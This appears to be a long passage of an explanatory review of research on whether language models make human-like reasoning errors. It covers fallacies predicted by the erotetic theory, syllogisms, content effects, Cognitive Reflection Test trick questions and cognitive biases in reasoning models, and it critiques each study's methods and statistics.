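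The models answered in their own words, after a reminder that nothing might follow from the premises. GPT-4.1-mini translated each conclusion into formal notation without seeing the premises, and the team checked a sample of the translations. A logic program then checked whether the conclusion followed, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicted it. The team dropped one model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because more than 20 percent of its answers could not be processed this way. It was probably one of the strongest models available, since the smaller Flash model of the same generation had the third-highest rating of the 38.

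An answer counted as correct if it followed from the premises. This standard is easy to meet, because a model can repeat a premise or answer that nothing follows. In one of the published examples, a model avoided the fallacy by replying that it could not conclude anything definite. A correct answer therefore shows that a model did not draw an invalid conclusion, but not that it could find an interesting valid one.

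### What changed with capability

Richardson and colleagues measured capability mainly by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare different models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

| Measure on the 383 problems | Relation to Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Fallacy share | Rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265 |
| Correct answers | None (correlation 0.004, p = 0.981) |
| Fallacies as a share of all answers | None that was significant |

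A rank correlation is 1 if the models come in the same order on both measures and 0 if the orders are unrelated, so 0.360 is a moderate trend with many exceptions. The linear correlation is 0.364, which means that differences in rating account for about 13 percent of the variation in the fallacy share. The p-value is calculated as if the 38 models were independent evidence, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral made 22 of them, and models from the same company tend to share much of their training.

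Chatbot Arena voters may favour models that sound human, which alone could produce a link between Arena scores and human-like errors. But the fallacy share also rose with two measures that don't depend on such votes: estimated training compute (rank correlation 0.489) and average scores on HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks.

In GPT-4, fallacies made up a larger share of errors because other errors disappeared. That can't fully explain the larger share among the higher-rated of these 38 models, because they were not right more often. If the share rises while the error rate stays level, the number of fallacies should rise too, yet the team found no significant trend in that number. The likely reason is that accuracy varied widely, from 18.6 to 91.7 percent with an average of 40.6, which can hide a moderate trend. The study therefore gives no evidence that stronger models commit more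 fallacies, though it doesn't rule out a small increase.

The share of errors that match the theory could also rise because stronger models read the problems more accurately. A weak model may confuse cosmic dust with vital mercury and draw a wrong conclusion that nobody would predict. A stronger model keeps the substances apart, and if it draws any new conclusion from the alchemy problem, the obvious one is that vital mercury affects spirits. Its errors would match the theory more often even if it reasoned quite differently from people.

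These possibilities are hard to separate. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, was given the premises that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. It wrongly concluded that moon 2 is visible. On the erotetic theory, the first premise raises the question of whether moon 2 is visible, and the second seems to answer it by repeating one of the alternatives. But a model that simply picked the statement that had appeared most often would give the same answer.

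In another published example, the match looks accidental. Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, answered with a predicted fallacy, then wrote an explanation in which an invented material both was and was not self-repairing. The theory doesn't describe reasoning like this. An explanation written after the answer may be unreliable, but the scoring would count the answer as human-like however the model reached it.

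The theory predicts a fallacy on all 383 problems, so they can't be used to check whether a model that commits those fallacies also avoids errors where people do, or draws unsupported conclusions everywhere. Control problems would help. When Mascarenhas and Koralus tested people, they included similar problems on which the theory predicted no fallacy, and few people got those wrong. The 383 problems also can't be used to check whether human-like correct answers and human-like errors increase together, which is what the shared-process explanation is about. The 61 older problems were better suited to testing that.

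The study also compares the models' answers with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same problems. Earlier experiments make the predictions credible for short problems like the alchemy one. Richardson and colleagues also cite unpublished data in which 60 percent of people accepted a fallacy about card players. But some of the generated problems have five premises, including several "or" statements, and people might well guess or give up on those.

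### Reversing the premises

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica had found one example of the premise-order effect that the theory predicts. GPT-4 committed the card fallacy when "There is a king" came after the "or" statement but not when it came before.

Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises for all 38 models and measured what share of each model's fallacies turned into correct answers. The share ranged from 20 to 88 percent, with a median of about 39 percent, and the reduction in fallacies was statistically significant in 27 models. In the experiment by Mascarenhas and Koralus, reversing the premises removed only about a tenth of people's fallacies. The two results are not directly comparable because the problems were different, but the effect in the models looks much stronger than the human effect it is supposed to mirror.

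Some of the fallacies may have disappeared only because the models were given the problems twice. The study reports no rerun of the problems in their original order, so it is hard to say how many.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems inconsistently, with a 60 percent chance of committing the fallacy on each one in either order, and otherwise answers correctly. In the first run it commits 60 fallacies. In the second run, with the premises reversed, 24 of those 60 become correct answers. The study's published percentages count only changes from fallacy to correct answer, so by that measure reversal has blocked 40 percent of the fallacies, about the same as the real median, even though order has no effect on this model. But 24 of the 40 problems it first got right have also become fallacies, so the total is still 60.

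Real models can show large changes in both directions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant statements changed 14.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers from correct to wrong and 14.6 percent from wrong to correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who counted only the improvements would have concluded that irrelevant statements help.

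A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would not vary in this way. But in the one reversed example that Richardson and colleagues print, the theme also changes, from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms. If this happened throughout, some fallacies may have disappeared because of the new wording. In the same 2026 experiments, shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while rewriting them completely lowered it by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. This shows that wording can matter much more than order, although those problems involved things such as chains of objects in front of and behind one another, so order may still matter for fallacies. The right baseline would therefore keep the original order and change the theme.

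Order also affects models in other kinds of reasoning, though not always in the direction the theory would suggest. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of logical conditions could all hold at once. Putting the conditions in random order changed performance on every type of problem and improved it on one. The proposed explanation is that related conditions placed side by side can form a misleading pattern, which leads the model to settle on the wrong structure too early. Something similar could produce the reversal effect even if models don't reason by raising and answering questions.

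*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of inference, putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0 to about 80 percent but made GPT-4 Turbo worse. On another type, most models did better with the specific premise first when given no worked examples, but often did better with the general premise first when given some. Because order effects vary this much, a reduction in fallacies after reversing the premises is weak evidence for the erotetic theory in particular.

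PyETR can also compute which fallacies the theory predicts will disappear when the premises are reversed and which will remain. This allows a more demanding test than the overall percentage of blocked fallacies, which can't show whether the models' fallacies disappeared on the problems where the theory predicts they should. If they disappeared mainly on those problems, general sensitivity to order would be a poor explanation.

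### From the first title to the second

The study first appeared in June 2025 as *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*. The title could mean that stronger models make a greater number of human-like errors, or that the errors they make are more human-like. The paper's results support only the second reading, but the team claimed the first in that version's introduction, writing that more capable models become significantly more likely to commit human-like errors.

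That version also called the finding inverse scaling, a term for abilities that get worse as models get larger or better in general. But more capable models made a different mix of errors, and neither their rate of correct answers nor their number of fallacies was significantly worse.

For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, Richardson and colleagues renamed the paper *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. Its abstract no longer mentions inverse scaling or convergence toward human-like cognition, and presents the method as a way to study "error composition rather than error rate". In the revised paper, they also make clear that their claim is correlational. The numbers are the same in both abstracts, so the change is in what the team was willing to conclude from them.

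The results also apply only to fairly quick answers. Richardson and colleagues limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) of thinking, and they ask for an immediate answer in the sample prompts they print. Models that can reason for longer may behave differently. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025.

The training data is the biggest gap in the evidence about where fallacies come from. Invented settings make it unlikely that a model had seen a particular problem before, but it could still have learned a pattern of bad inference, such as affirming the consequent, from other text and applied it to a problem about alchemy or cosmic dust. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that copying could therefore explain the trend. Fine-tuning could explain it too. The researchers couldn't separate these causes with either the 61 problems or the 383,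 because they could change the questions but not the training data.

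## Syllogisms: where models share human mistakes and where they do not

Testing a model before any fine-tuning rules out one of those causes. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) compared Google's PaLM 2 with 139 people on syllogisms, short arguments that psychologists have studied since the early twentieth century. PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the study covers every type of syllogism and used versions of the model that had only been pretrained.

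### The 64 types

A syllogism has two premises about three groups, such as artists, bakers and chemists. One group, here the bakers, appears in both premises, and the task is to work out what follows about the other two. Each premise takes one of four forms: all artists are bakers, some artists are bakers, no artists are bakers, or some artists are not bakers. Each premise can also name its two groups in either order, so there are eight versions of each premise and 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs.

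For 27 of these pairs, at least one conclusion about artists and chemists follows. People easily see that if some artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. For the other 37, the right answer is "nothing follows". For example, if all artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists, the bakers who are chemists might not be artists. The count of 27 assumes, as Aristotle's logic does, that every group has at least one member.

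Almost everyone answers incorrectly when given the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. Only 3 percent of the human answers gave this conclusion. The mistake is easier to see with familiar groups. No cats are dogs and all dogs are mammals, but cats are mammals too.

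Reversing these premises doesn't help people. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a review of six studies in which only 1 percent of people got the reversed version right.

### PaLM 2 and 139 people

The human answers came from an earlier online experiment. Each person saw all 64 types of syllogism once and chose among the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". Eisape and colleagues gave four sizes of PaLM 2 the same nine options, in random order, and told the models to think step by step. They wrote 30 versions of each type about groups with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that knowledge of the world would help little. For each version, they drew 30 answers from each model and took the most frequent one as its response. Each answer could be at most 75 tokens, enough for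 only a few sentences of reasoning.

On the 27 types with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75 percent of the time. Accuracy generally rose with size, although the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest. Every type the models did poorly on is also hard for people. On the pair about artists, bakers and chemists, accuracy was very low at every size and fell as the models grew.

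A low score on a type can mean that most people make the same mistake or that they make many different ones, and only a shared mistake counts as a characteristic fallacy. To tell these cases apart, the team measured how spread out the answers were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers that each option received. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and about 2.2 if all nine options are equally popular. Suppose 10 percent of people solve each of two problems. On the first problem, 80 percent choose the same wrong option and 10 percent choose a second wrong option, so the entropy is about 0.64. On the second problem, the wrong answers are split evenly among the other eight options, so the entropy is about 2.2.

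When people do badly on a type of syllogism, they usually disagree about the answer, so low accuracy goes with high entropy. Eisape and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship and looked for types far from it, where most answers were wrong but consistent. The three types that stood out most in the human data also stood out in PaLM 2. Across all 27 types, larger models' distances from the line tended to match the human distances more closely. So the larger models were more accurate overall but somewhat more prone to the mistakes that people make with confidence. This resembles the rise in fallacy share from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but here fine-tuning cannot be the cause.

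The models also shared a human preference about word order. When the first premise mentions artists and then bakers, and the second mentions bakers and then chemists, people favour conclusions that start with artists, even though the order makes no difference to what logically follows. The preference was moderately stronger in all four models than in people, and it did not clearly grow with model size. As with premise order, the models may not have learned this preference from people.

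### Higher scores without better logic

The larger models did far better than people on some types of syllogism. For example, if some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists, it follows that some artists are not chemists. People do barely better than chance on this type, while the two largest models were much more accurate. Eisape and colleagues conclude that models can overcome some of the human biases in their training text.

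Some of the advantage may come from scoring only the most frequent of 30 answers. Like the invented model that always gives the most common answer, a model scored this way avoids errors that vary from person to person but repeats those that most people share. PaLM 2's results roughly fit this pattern.

A crude rule about wording can also produce a high score. According to the atmosphere theory, an old account of human errors, people match the conclusion to the wording of the premises, choosing a negative conclusion if either premise is negative and a conclusion with "some" if either premise contains "some". Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the answers of LLaMA-3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, were compatible with this theory.

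The rule gives the right form of conclusion for 22 of the 27 types. Choosing at random which group to name first would then give the right answer on about 15 types, or 56 percent, which is already better than people do. Always choosing the correct order would give a score of 81 percent. A score of 75 percent is therefore weak evidence of logical reasoning. The rule fails on five types, including the one with the artists, bakers and chemists, where it gives the usual human answer that no artists are chemists.

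Because the rule works so often, a model could learn it from valid arguments alone and then commit the fallacy. The shared-process explanation requires this to be possible, but the process here is much simpler than the one in the erotetic theory. The model also might not get this process from people, since it could find the same regularity in the wording of valid arguments.

People's answers to syllogisms follow patterns that even a tiny network can learn. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained networks on the distribution of people's answers to about four fifths of the 64 types of syllogism, then used them to predict the answers for the rest. The best network had only 470 parameters, and its predictions correlated at 0.82 with people's actual answers.

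This complicates testing the copying explanation by deleting a fallacy from the training text, because a model may be able to infer the missing fallacy from any related ones that remain. It doesn't show that a model can learn human errors from correct judgments, since the training data included the errors.

### The missing answer

PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows" on the 37 types of syllogism where that is the correct answer, so its accuracy on them was close to zero. Random guessing among the nine options would have been right 11 percent of the time. People are also reluctant to answer that nothing follows, but much less so.

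This changes the comparison between PaLM 2 and people. In the six earlier studies that Bertolazzi and colleagues cite, people were right about 45 percent of the time on the 27 types of syllogism with a valid conclusion and 41 percent of the time on the other 37, or about 43 percent across all 64. A model that scores 75 percent on the 27 and zero on the 37 averages 32 percent.

The prompt was partly responsible for the models' failure to answer "nothing follows", since Eisape and colleagues could get that answer by posing the problems differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested several Pythia and LLaMA models and found that fine-tuning on instructions always improved accuracy on the 37 types of syllogism with no valid conclusion, but reduced it on the 27 types that have one. Even the best model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 70B, reached only 32.5 percent accuracy on the 37 types.

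If the models had learned the human process, we would expect them to answer "nothing follows" about as often as people do. The atmosphere rule fits the models better here, because it always produces a conclusion.

Eisape and colleagues also compared PaLM 2 with mReasoner, a program based on the theory of mental models. The program sets up a few imaginary individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them and sometimes searches for counterexamples. The team reports evidence that larger models reason more deliberately, meaning that they do more of this searching. This finding is hard to reconcile with the results on the 37 types, where a successful search for counterexamples should lead to the answer "nothing follows".

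### Believable conclusions

Eisape and colleagues chose unrelated groups to limit the influence of what the models knew about the world. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) studied that influence directly. In one of its examples, all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. People often call this argument valid. They are much less likely to accept the argument that all students read and some readers are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid because the readers in the second premise might not be students.

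Psychologists call it a content effect when people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. In a classic experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

The team wrote new syllogisms so that the models could not have memorised them. Both the valid and the invalid syllogisms included believable and unbelievable conclusions. Another set used nonsense words. The team gave the problems to people and to five models, including Chinchilla, which was only pretrained, and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had fine-tuned.

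People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic led to the same answer. Their main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. People and three of the models were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 showed no such difference. Even among problems of the same kind, those that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too.

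The effect was larger on harder tasks. When asked to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models were usually right, and believability made no significant difference to accuracy. Content mattered much more on Wason's card task. People find it hard to test an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers, but they do better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They then realize they should check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old. People and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed weaker signs of this effect. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but realistic rules also helped the models more than they helped people.

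### Why judging by belief usually works

A conclusion's believability is a useful guide to whether an argument is valid, because an argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. A true conclusion doesn't prove that the argument is valid, but in ordinary writing most arguments for true conclusions may well be good ones.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 arguments, all with true premises. Of these, 900 are valid and 100 are invalid, and half of the invalid ones happen to have true conclusions. A reader who knows which conclusions are true and calls only those arguments valid will be right about the 900 valid arguments and the 50 invalid ones with false conclusions, or 95 percent of the total. In an experiment with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, where half of each kind have believable conclusions, the same reader will be right only half the time.

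A single habit can therefore produce both good judgments and a characteristic fallacy, and a model could learn it from text in which every argument is correctly labelled. This supports the general form of Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's argument without relying on the erotetic theory. However, it is weaker evidence that models learn a specifically human process, because knowing what is true is useful to anything that learns to predict ordinary text or to get by in the world. People and models may have learned the same habit separately.

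The experiment cannot exclude copying either, because the models' training text presumably also contained bad arguments that writers accepted for their conclusions.

Research on the inner workings of models suggests that belief adds to a logical mechanism without replacing it. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) identified a set of model parts that was both necessary and sufficient for the types of syllogism on which models reached at least 60 percent accuracy. These parts suppress the term that appears in both premises, which leaves the two that belong in the conclusion. They worked whatever the argument was about, but other parts that encode common knowledge partly interfered with them. This matches Lampinen and colleagues' observation that people and models both respond to logic but belief distorts their answers.

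### Content effects in 2026

One 2026 task in SemEval, an annual series of language technology competitions, was to judge whether syllogisms in English and 11 other languages are valid, regardless of how plausible they are. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

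The English test had 191 arguments, divided into four groups by whether they were valid and whether they were plausible. The organisers measured the content effect by averaging four gaps in accuracy, two between plausible and implausible arguments and two between valid and invalid ones. A score of zero means a system was equally accurate in all four groups.

This measure captures more than the effect of belief. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of valid arguments and 75 percent of invalid ones right, regardless of plausibility. Two of the gaps are 0 and the other two are 20, so its content effect is 10, even though content has no effect on its answers.

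At least nine teams achieved 100 percent accuracy and a content effect of zero on the English test. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these systems. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrites each argument in a standard form with letters, such as "All B are A", and a short program looks up whether the pattern is valid. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score with a similar design. Because the language model in such a system does not decide whether the argument is valid, the perfect scores are little evidence of how models reason.

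When Gemini 3 Flash judged the arguments by itself, it was right 98.43 percent of the time, with a content effect of 2.13. An unbiased model could easily get the same result. As Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, point out, random errors never fall perfectly evenly across the four groups. They calculate that an unbiased model with accuracy a, tested on N arguments per group, should have an average measured content effect of about

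200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With 98 percent accuracy and about 48 arguments per group, this gives 2.3. In their simulations, only four submissions to the English task had a content effect that chance could not easily explain. The set-up still mattered. In a preliminary comparison on unmodified English arguments, Muhamad and colleagues recorded 92.10 percent accuracy and a content effect of 10.63.

One published example of bias in Gemini 3 Flash is questionable. The model accepted the argument that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. The organisers had labelled this argument invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute the error to the conclusion's plausibility. But the conclusion follows from the second premise, given the competition's assumption that every group has members. Kartáč and colleagues found arguments of this form in the test and explain that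 they do not meet the formal definition of a syllogism, because one group appears in all three statements.

Smaller models still had clear difficulties. Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge 500 arguments from the training set. It was right 84.17 percent of the time and had a content effect of 14.67, compared with about 4 expected by chance. When they translated the arguments into logical formulas first, accuracy fell to 79.22 percent and the content effect rose to 20.21. The formulas still contained the names of the groups, so the model could still tell what the argument was about.

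### Training on correct syllogisms

If a model learns these errors from text, training on the right kind of correct examples might remove them. Bertolazzi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Pythia-1.4B and LLaMA-3 8B, on correctly solved syllogisms made of nonsense words, so beliefs about the world could not help. Each pass through the training data contained one example of each of the 64 types of syllogism, with new words every time.

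The team then tested the models on problems that used real words, 640 with premises that are true in the real world and 270 with correct conclusions that contradict what people know. Both models scored at or near 100 percent, including on the types where no conclusion follows, and the content effect disappeared.

When the prompt included five solved examples, the models did better on types of syllogism with a valid conclusion, but the content effect remained, and they more often gave conclusions that contradicted each other. They still struggled to answer "nothing follows", even when all five examples were of the same type as the test problem and had that answer.

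Two entries in the 2026 competition suggest that the choice of training examples matters. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, on the competition's syllogisms about real things. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-7B after replacing the real things with abstract placeholders.

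| Model judging the English test by itself | Accuracy | Content effect | Average effect expected by chance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no extra training | 98.43% | 2.13 | about 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with placeholders | 96.34% | 2.15 | about 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-large, trained on real things | 90.05% | 9.57 | about 4.9 |

Only Flan-T5-large had a content effect well above the chance average. It tended to accept invalid arguments and made more mistakes on plausible ones, as judging by belief would produce. But the two fine-tuned models differ greatly in size and design, so the training examples may not explain the gap. Some of the competition's training data was also mislabeled. Kartáč and colleagues traced ten of their system's apparent errors on the first 500 examples to wrong labels.

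These results show that fine-tuning on correct solutions can remove a fallacy, at least on problems like those in the training data, as Koralus and Wang-Maścianica expected. They do not count against their claim about ordinary human text, because the nonsense syllogisms included every deceptive type and believability could not help solve them.

The fine-tuned models may also have learned 64 patterns instead of a general method for finding what follows. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added a third and fourth premise, these models' accuracy fell more sharply than that of models with examples in the prompt, though it stayed much higher. A harder test would exclude from the training data every type of syllogism with a strong human fallacy, including the one about artists, bakers and chemists. If a model trained on the remaining types then concluded that no artists are chemists, it would have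 made the human error after training only on correct answers. However, the atmosphere rule could have led it to that conclusion as easily as anything learned from people.

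## Trick questions and models that reason before answering

In the syllogism study, PaLM 2 had room for only a few sentences of reasoning, and many models in the other tests answered immediately. Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to study the mistakes people make when they accept the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

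The ball costs 5 cents. If it costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The answer that comes to mind, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

People who answer 10 cents have subtracted $1.00 from the total, which would be correct if the bat cost $1.00. Many ordinary shopping problems are solved this way, so a model could also learn the habit from correct solutions.

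The test has two other classic problems. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines take 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, not 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), people's scores predict how well they do on other reasoning tasks, even after allowing for intelligence. But the classic problems are now so well known that many people have already seen them, and language models almost certainly have too.

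### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT-4

To get around this, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 50 new versions of each problem. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, so the camera costs 20 cents, not 40. They gave the 150 problems to a series of OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of 455 people.

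The oldest and smallest models mostly gave answers that nobody would predict, such as "a lot" when asked for a number of days. Larger models gave the intuitive wrong answer instead. The largest GPT-3 models gave it on 70 to 90 percent of the problems, more often than people did. The next models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, hardly ever gave it.

| Answers to the 150 problems | People | GPT-3 (davinci-003) | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
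|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 5% | 59% | 96% |
| Intuitive but wrong | 55% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Wrong in another way (calculated) | 7% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Fallacy share of wrong answers (calculated) | about 89% | about 84% | about 37% | 0% |

These models are long out of date, but their results differ from those of the earlier tests. Almost all of GPT-4's errors on Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's 61 problems were predicted fallacies, while none of its errors here were. Both teams tested GPT-4 in 2023, so the difference probably has more to do with the problems than with changes in the model. The bat-and-ball problem has a standard solution that is easy to find online, but some of the 61 problems test predictions that nobody had checked before. The share of a model's errors that are fallacies therefore depends heavily on which fallacies the test includes.

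In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the misleading phrase or number pattern from the problems. GPT-3 then answered 86 to 100 percent of each kind correctly, which shows that poor arithmetic did not cause its original errors. Hagendorff and Fabi also tested BLOOM and LLaMA, two models released without fine-tuning. These gave the intuitive wrong answer to 56 and 63 percent of the trick questions, so pretraining alone can produce such errors.

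### Was the fallacy gone or only hidden?

The ChatGPT models also usually wrote out their reasoning. About 97 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and 85 percent of ChatGPT-4's included it, while GPT-3 usually replied with a phrase or a sentence. A model processes the text it has already written as it generates more, so it can use earlier steps to work out its answer. The ChatGPT models may have avoided wrong answers only because they wrote out these steps first, and might still have made the same mistakes if they had answered immediately.

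Hagendorff and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning by adding it to one model and taking it away from others. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent because it often set up or carried out the calculation badly.

They then asked the ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell from 95 to 88 percent, and its intuitive errors rose from 0 to 10 percent. Written reasoning had therefore prevented a fallacy on about one problem in ten, but ChatGPT-4 answered most problems correctly without it. In the published version of the study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski conclude that written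 reasoning cannot fully explain the improvement.

A model can answer quickly and correctly by applying a memorised formula, even when a problem has new names and numbers to stop it from repeating a memorised answer. For problems like the bat and ball, the formula is to subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result. The machine problems only require repeating the time in the question, and the lily-pad problems only require subtracting one day. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on the machine problems rose from 2 to 92 percent. The lily-pad problems took seven examples to reach 92 percent, and the bat-and-ball problems took 30 to reach 78 percent.

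Semantic illusions are questions that contain a false assumption, and formulas don't help with them. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família church in Madrid. Most people name Antoni Gaudí and overlook that the church is in Barcelona. On 50 such questions, people noticed the mistake 26 percent of the time, GPT-3 18 percent and ChatGPT-4 88 percent. The ChatGPT models noticed the mistakes without writing out their reasoning, so they had learned more than three formulas. The team checked that a model knew the relevant fact before counting its answer as an intuitive error.

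OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning the GPT-3 model in the table, and the two were probably about the same size. This suggests that fine-tuning caused the change, but OpenAI did not publish enough detail to show how. Human ratings may have favoured careful answers, or the training examples may have included similar trick questions.

### Puzzles with the trick taken out

To test whether a model has only learned to distrust obvious answers, researchers can give it similar problems where the obvious answer is right. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Jev, which chooses from a list of options and writes no reasoning. Jev chose the correct answer to 99 percent of the same 150 problems and to 96 percent of versions without the trap, so it was not simply rejecting answers that looked obvious.

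The list of options makes the test easier, because Jev only has to check each price against the question. But this does not fully explain its score. Hagendorff and Fabi also gave GPT-3 the problems as multiple choice, and it still chose the intuitive wrong answer 73 percent of the time.

Models do much worse on altered riddles. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each so that the literal answer was correct. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer involves no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question ten times with extended reasoning turned off. A group of 100 people answered six questions each on paper.

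The models got 84.9 percent of the real riddles right but 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People got 50.5 percent of the real riddles right and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

Memory seems to be part of the reason. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 percent of each real riddle, some completed up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version. These mistakes come from human text, but few people would make them, such as by assuming that a horse is called Friday when the riddle says the cowboy leaves on Monday.

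Extended reasoning does not always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that answer as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and gave the famous Fibonacci sequence.

### More reasoning, the same biases

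Trick questions have right answers that careful work can find, but many other biases affect estimates and choices where no calculation gives the answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces six of these biases. It used 30 short management scenarios, five for each bias. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter. For example, one version might mention an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate.

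Each model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 points. If μ_C is its average answer to the plain version, μ_T its average answer to the version with the extra detail, and n the number of points on the scale, the bias score is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) ÷ (n − 1)

The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the model's answer moves in the same direction as people's answers. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.16 means the irrelevant detail moved the average answer by 1.6 points.

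Kraishan tested seven models from four families, pairing each reasoning model with a counterpart that did not reason. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models had thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens, and each answered every question version ten times at each setting. The experiment took 12,350 calls.

The limits often had little effect on how many tokens the models used for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and only 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every positive limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often went over the lowest limit, and their reasoning could not be turned off. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used, not with the limit.

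Reasoning models were no less biased than the models they were paired with. The average size of their bias was 0.031 higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. No model's bias reliably shrank as the model used more tokens.

| Bias | What it means in people | Average score | Result in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.163 | Same direction as people |
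| Framing | Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.336 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | A loss counts for more than an equal gain | −0.586 | Probably reversed, but the five scenarios disagree |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Possibly reversed |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment makes people continue a failing plan | −0.070 | Possibly reversed |
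| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.035 | No clear bias |

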